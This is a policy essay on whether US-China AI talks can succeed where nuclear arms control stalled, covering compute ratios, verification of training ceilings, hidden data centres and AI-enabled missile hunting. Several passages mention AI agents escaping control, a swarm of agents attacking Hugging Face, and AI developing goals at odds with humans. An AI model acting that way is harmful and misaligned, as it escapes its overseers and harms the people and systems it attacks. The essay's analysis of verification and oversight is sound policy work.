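In early 2024 the United States proposed a nuclear crisis hotline, and China gave no substantive answer. In September 2026 China agreed to a channel for AI incidents less than a week after Scott Bessent proposed one in New York. AI appears to be the easier subject, though this comparison slightly overstates the difference.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies the AI dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and accidents less dangerous. They include no limits, enforcement or verification, so Lonergan does not count them as arms control. China has accepted nuclear confidence-building measures too, such as the 1998 non-targeting pledge. Neither government has yet asked the other to limit its AI, so the best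 way to judge whether China would resist is to examine how well each of its reasons for resisting nuclear talks applies to AI.

### Unequal computing power

Companies train the most capable AI models on specialised chips, and China has a small share of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese owners hold 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about one in 18. The estimates count chips by owner, so they leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Even so, the gap in hardware is much wider than today's gap in warheads, and close to the twenty-to-one nuclear ratio that Fu Cong complained about in 2020.

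The gap between the models themselves is much smaller. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, write that observers see China as slightly behind the United States in cutting-edge AI. China's nuclear arsenal is much further behind, even after its recent growth.

A small gap in AI may matter more than a large gap in warheads. A country with enough surviving missiles to destroy several cities can deter an opponent that has far more, but nobody knows how much AI is enough to deter an opponent. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, until countries that started behind cannot practically catch up. A Chinese leader who believed this would not want an agreement that kept China in second place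 even for a few years.

Whether an AI agreement would make China's inferiority permanent depends on what it limits. A freeze on the number of chips would, just as a freeze on warheads would. An equal ceiling on the size of training runs would have nearly the opposite effect. Suppose American companies use 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations to train their largest models and Chinese companies use 10<sup>26</sup>. A ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup> would keep American training runs at their current size and let Chinese ones grow tenfold. The Americans would still have more chips for running models and testing new methods, so their lead would shrink but probably not disappear.

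China's argument about unequal arsenals is therefore a good objection to a chip freeze but not to a ceiling on training. Washington would be more likely than Beijing to object to a ceiling. Lonergan notes that Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, quotes an American legislator who feared that aggressive regulation would mean "ceding ground to China". It also reports that the Chinese government backed away from stricter safety rules amid arguments that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

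In 1982 Huang Hua said that whoever leads an arms race wants to freeze it. The American government leads in AI but does not want a freeze, so the usual pattern of nuclear talks, in which Washington asks for limits and Beijing refuses, does not apply. Bessent still gave Beijing some reason for suspicion in May, when he said that the United States could hold AI talks with China because "we are in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Lim and Kok report that Beijing objects to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up.

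China would also find it awkward to stay away from AI talks, because its diplomats present it as a leader in making rules for the technology. Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) quotes Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, calling for "a fairer and more equitable global AI governance system" with the United Nations at its centre. But China has called for complete nuclear disarmament since the 1960s without accepting limits on its arsenal, so its statements about AI are better evidence of whether it will attend talks than of what it will sign.

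### Who has more to hide

China hides its mobile missiles because an enemy that found them could destroy them. This reason does not apply to most AI hardware, because a large data centre is a fixed building that uses as much electricity as a town, and its owner usually announces it.

The valuable secrets in AI are training methods, military uses and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and are all anyone needs to copy it. American companies have more to lose from openness because their models are better and they mostly keep the weights secret. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, partly arguing that this lets cybersecurity teams inspect and adapt them, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky,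 2026) reports that Bessent said he wanted the two leading AI powers to be more open with each other. If that meant opening up the models, American companies would have to change more than Chinese ones.

China still has things to hide. A full count of its chips would show how well American export controls were working and which Chinese companies had evaded them. The Chinese and American militaries also keep their uses of AI secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) advises governments not to put AI data centres inside sensitive military sites, where they would be much harder to inspect. A government that wanted to avoid inspection could deliberately put its data centres there.

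### What inspectors could check

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of an AI agreement into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a country's declared uses of its chips are what it says they are, and they must make sure that it has no undeclared ones, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. The paper describes six ways of doing this:

- security features inside the chips, which could keep a record of what the chips have done;
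- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary intelligence work.

Governments could begin the last three soon, but a whistleblower programme depends on insiders who are willing to talk, which would be very risky for an engineer in a secret state project. The three technical methods could be more exact, and could let inspectors check a claim about a model without seeing its weights, which would ease much of the American worry about theft. Engineers have not yet built many of these tools or tested them against someone determined to cheat.

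Hidden data centres are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten measure a data centre's size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 of these needs about 10 megawatts of power and unusually large cooling equipment for a building of its size, so satellites can usually find it. One image classifier they cite identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. A government actively hiding a site might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although Koopmanschap and Barten think the upper end would be difficult.

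How much these hidden chips matter depends on the limit an agreement sets on training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would prohibit training runs above a fixed size, with ceilings from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The table below shows roughly how long a hidden site would need to reach three of these ceilings, assuming each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second.

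| Hidden chips | Ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> | Ceiling of 10<sup>25</sup> | Ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A cheater would have to hide about 100,000 chips for most of a year to exceed the highest ceiling, but could exceed the lowest within a month using 1,000 chips, which no satellite could pick out. A high ceiling would not stay useful for long, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the ceiling, and each reduction would make cheating easier to hide.

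New chips are easier to track than existing ones because very few companies can make them. TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced processors, three companies make the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could in principle track each chip from the factory to the data centre.

But TSMC is Taiwanese and does most of its advanced manufacturing in Taiwan, so inspectors would need the cooperation of a government that Beijing regards as illegitimate. China would probably object to any agreement that treated Taiwan as a party. China makes AI chips too, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories. Koopmanschap and Barten leave such political questions aside, including how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

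None of this would reveal much about military AI. Baker and colleagues deal with projects that use thousands of chips for months, whereas a program that picks out targets or filters warning data may run on a few. A treaty like New START also relies on counting objects such as warheads, which can't be copied the way an AI model can. Copying a model may leave no trace that an inspector could find.

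### Finding the hidden launchers

AI is also relevant to the older argument about China's ability to retaliate, because software can search satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals for missile launchers much faster than human analysts can. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) already described American efforts to find missiles in North Korea, Iran and elsewhere. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that future AI systems might pinpoint every mobile launcher and reveal where submarines are.

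China has particular reason to worry because it relies heavily on mobile missiles. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* judges that China's noisy submarines probably could not survive, and that in a crisis American and allied forces would probably confine them to waters near China, out of range of most of the United States.

The earlier example of a country with 50 launchers shows how much difference better searching could make. The attacker had located 30 launchers and had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of them, so about 23 of the 50 survived. Now suppose AI helps the attacker find 15 of the 20 hidden launchers. It can aim at 45, of which four or five survive, and with the five it never found, that leaves nine or ten. The last column again assumes 44 interceptors that each hit half the time.

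| Force | Hidden launchers found | Average surviving | Warheads getting through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 launchers | none of 20 | 23 | 6 |
| 50 launchers | 15 of 20 | 9 or 10 | fewer than 1 |
| 500 launchers | none of 200 | 230 | 208 |
| 500 launchers | 150 of 200 | 95 | 73 |

For the smaller force, the searching and the interceptors reinforce each other. The number of survivors falls by more than half, but the number of warheads that get through falls by about nine-tenths. The larger force also loses most of its survivors, but it can still destroy dozens of cities. AI therefore gives China another reason to build more launchers and to refuse a low limit on them.

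The attack would be harder than the example suggests. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an attacker must simultaneously prevent the victim from launching on warning and destroy its submarines and mobile launchers. A launcher that a satellite found an hour ago may also have moved. The blogger pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, points out that China keeps its launchers in garrisons in peacetime, so a surprise attacker would hardly need AI to find them. Better tracking matters once the launchers have dispersed. In pimpale's view, AI could still locate most of them at that point, but the defender could take countermeasures.

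pimpale also thinks AI could make interceptors so cheap that the United States could afford thousands on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. This is speculative, and Golden Dome's present costs point the other way. Chinese planners cannot ignore the possibility, though, because they are designing forces that must last for decades.

One Chinese response is to react faster. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* warns that the Chinese military's emphasis on speed and its attempts to merge data from many sensors weaken an important safeguard, which requires two different kinds of sensor, such as a satellite and a radar, to each detect an attack before anyone responds. If software blends their data into a single judgement, a false alarm from one could look as though the other had independently confirmed it.

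Negotiators would struggle to remove this danger. China could ask the United States not to use AI to hunt for its missiles, but no inspector could confirm that American analysts had complied. Aarne and Petrie suggest hardware that might one day guarantee that one country's AI will not undermine another's nuclear deterrent. Until someone builds and tests it, China would have to trust the American promise.

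AI could make nuclear limits harder to agree on. The researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that nuclear weapons have long made it difficult for any state to fully impose its will on a rival that has them. If Chinese leaders fear falling behind in AI, a secure nuclear arsenal becomes more valuable to them as insurance. That fear could lead them to support AI talks while resisting nuclear limits.

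### Export controls and distillation

China suspects that arms control is a form of containment, and it has a similar suspicion about AI safety. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports China's argument that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. The evidence for containment is stronger in AI than in nuclear matters, because American officials openly restrict China's access to advanced chips and say they want to stay ahead. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China sees a "zero sum" American attitude as the main problem.

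Americans have their own grievance about distillation, in which a company sends many questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. The company acquires some of the rival's abilities at much lower cost. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, probably with their government's knowledge. China called the accusation "groundless".

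The accusation that Chinese developers copy the answers of American models recalls the Cox Report of 1999, after which American and Chinese weapons scientists stopped visiting each other's laboratories. Officials from the two countries still met to discuss AI 12 days after the accusation, but it may limit what they can do together. Testing a model thoroughly requires asking it many questions, and an American company that suspects Chinese developers of copying its model's answers will not want them to run the tests. Exchanging test methods would be safer than exchanging access to models.

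The chip restrictions have not stopped the talks either. The two sides left the restrictions out of their September discussion of an alert system, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November the United States tightened the restrictions three days before the Shenzhen summit, but Xi still talked to Trump about AI. By contrast, China cited arms sales to Taiwan as its reason for suspending the nuclear talks in 2024.

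Chinese leaders may be more willing to keep AI separate from other disputes, or they may simply have wanted good summits in 2026. The second explanation is hard to rule out because nuclear contacts also improved that year. If China kept the AI channel open during a serious dispute over chips or Taiwan, that would support the first explanation.

Export controls could also give negotiators something to trade. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers used its chips, it could ease bans that apply to whole countries. China would get more computing power, and the United States would get some assurance about how China used it. Nuclear talks have rarely offered China such a concrete exchange. But monitored chips could also be used for spying. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in a chip designed for the Chinese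 market. Nvidia denied installing any.

### What is different about AI

Governments own every nuclear weapon, but private companies build the leading AI models. The swarm of 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, belonged to OpenAI. A president who promises to report AI accidents could therefore first learn of one from the victim. Lim and Kok note that the proposed alert system doesn't include companies. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at a Singapore school of international studies, told them that companies in both countries would keep seeking an advantage whatever the governments agreed.

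Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that people often overstate the problems that private companies and rapid change create for agreements. Companies have already published some of their standards and testing practices, so governments can refer to these in an agreement without revealing classified programmes. The centre also thinks that how fast armed forces adopt AI matters more than how fast laboratories improve it. Armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement could stay relevant for years. This second argument is more convincing for rules about how armed forces use AI than for limits on training, which better algorithms could quickly make ineffective.

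AI accidents and misuse also threaten both governments, and Chinese officials seem readier to admit this danger than that of accidental nuclear war. Bessent's list of subjects for future talks includes AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons skills to non-state groups. Neither government would want a terrorist group to have those skills, whichever country's model supplied them. Lonergan adds that China's leaders see AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's security, which gives them a domestic reason to care.

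The strongest recent statement came from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Days before the Shenzhen summit, it warned that rapidly improving AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the article did not call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

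In *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Yang (2026) compares AI risk to a disease. A missile threatens the country it is aimed at, but a disease can spread from wherever it starts, so an early warning helps everybody. Yet governments sometimes hide outbreaks, as Chinese officials did in 2003 when they concealed the extent of the SARS epidemic in Beijing for weeks. A government might hide an escaped AI model for the same reasons, to avoid embarrassment at home and blame from abroad.

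Finally, China has no long record of refusing AI agreements. Its nuclear diplomats have repeated some of their arguments since the 1960s, but official AI talks with the United States began in 2024. The habit of refusing could still carry over to AI, because AsiaOne reports that China has assigned AI to the foreign ministry's arms control department, which also handled the suspended nuclear talks. So far, that department has mostly not run the new dialogue, because He Lifeng has the leading role.

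### Will the AI talks stall too?

The history of crisis hotlines supports the sceptics. AsiaOne quotes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, a co-author of the seat-belt argument, as saying that in a crisis it "may take days if not longer" for Chinese leaders to settle on a response and let anyone speak to the Americans. AI would make this delay more dangerous because, according to experts in the same report, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether an attack was deliberate.

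Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful. He told Lim and Kok that an alert system does not need "strategic mutual trust", only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable. Chen expects substance "only after mutual trust is built". Nuclear negotiators have also disagreed for decades about whether trust must come first. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline during the Cold War without trusting each other, which supports Sun's view, but China's failure to answer hotline calls supports Chen's. Harjani, somewhere in between, thinks both countries could easily set up an alert system but wonders whether they would use it properly.

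Perry World House sees more promise in the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons than in either subject alone. Concern about AI has already led to modest progress on nuclear risk, and the centre wants to find more measures Beijing might support. The best evidence for this view is the Lima sentence, which China accepted while refusing to hold nuclear arms control talks. But it is only one case, and neither country had to give anything up.

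In Washington, opponents of cooperation fear that it would slow the United States down. Some people who want a slowdown share part of this fear. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a safety slowdown in September but wrote in the same essay that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". The worry is a reasonable objection to a cap on training, but it makes little sense as an objection to incident notices, which, as Lonergan says, would not restrain innovation or change the balance of power in AI.

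Former American officials have made a more self-interested case for talking. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that they think AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it would also confirm what Chinese officers suspected about the military exchanges of the 1990s. The American public seems less divided. In a September poll commissioned by the Nuclear Threat Initiative with ReThink Media, 85 per cent of registered voters supported working with China to reduce AI risks. The question and the sponsor probably both raised that figure, since few people oppose reducing risks in general.

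### The proposals, from notices to limits

Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University and Melanie Sisson of Brookings made the most detailed recent proposals in companion essays, which Brookings published as *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both had taken part in the unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University. AsiaOne summarises their proposals.

Jiang would forbid AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons and from attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare systems. He wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents, because one country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack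 and retaliate. Over the hotline, a country could explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

Sisson proposes that only humans be allowed to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. This would reduce the risk of an accidental attack. But a president could still order a deliberate one, so Chinese planners who worry about a disarming strike would gain little.

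The table arranges these and other proposals roughly by how much secrecy each country would have to give up. "Equality" refers to whether both countries would have to accept the same rule.

| Proposal | Who supports it | What each country would reveal | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices of AI incidents | Both governments, in principle | That a model had escaped or caused harm, and some technical details | None needed |
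| Military hotline for AI incidents | Jiang | Whether anyone had authorised an operation | None needed |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent | How its companies test models | None needed |
| Ban on AI launching nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command by itself | Jiang; Sisson supports a similar rule for cyberattacks | Almost nothing, because nobody could check | Same rule for both |
| Shared definition of human control | Jiang | How its armed forces divide decisions between people and machines | Same wording for both |
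| Verified tests before release | An example in Baker and colleagues | Models and data, through tools that keep them confidential | Same tests for both |
| Register of AI chips | Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare | The number and location of its chips | Same reporting rule, though it would expose China's shortage |
| Verified ceiling on training | Four of the eight | All its large data centres and what they run | Same ceiling, which would stop the leader first |

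China's nuclear record suggests that it would find the first four easiest to accept. Like the non-targeting pledge and China's launch notices to Russia, they would not limit any capability China needs or require inspections. A shared definition would probably be harder to accept because it would force both armed forces to say how they use AI, and China declined to endorse the more detailed text on military AI in Seoul.

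The last three would need inspectors or monitoring devices, and China has never let foreigners verify limits on its nuclear forces. But American AI firms would also resist monitors in their data centres, and Washington would probably refuse a ceiling that let China catch up.

Among measures that need verification, tests before a model's release may be the most useful place to start. Both countries could use the same tests without locking in either one's position in the race, and companies in both already test their models. Neither government would have to list its chips. It would be hard to prove that a company had released the same model it tested without letting a rival copy it. Engineers could try out tools for proving this on older or openly published models, which have little left to steal.
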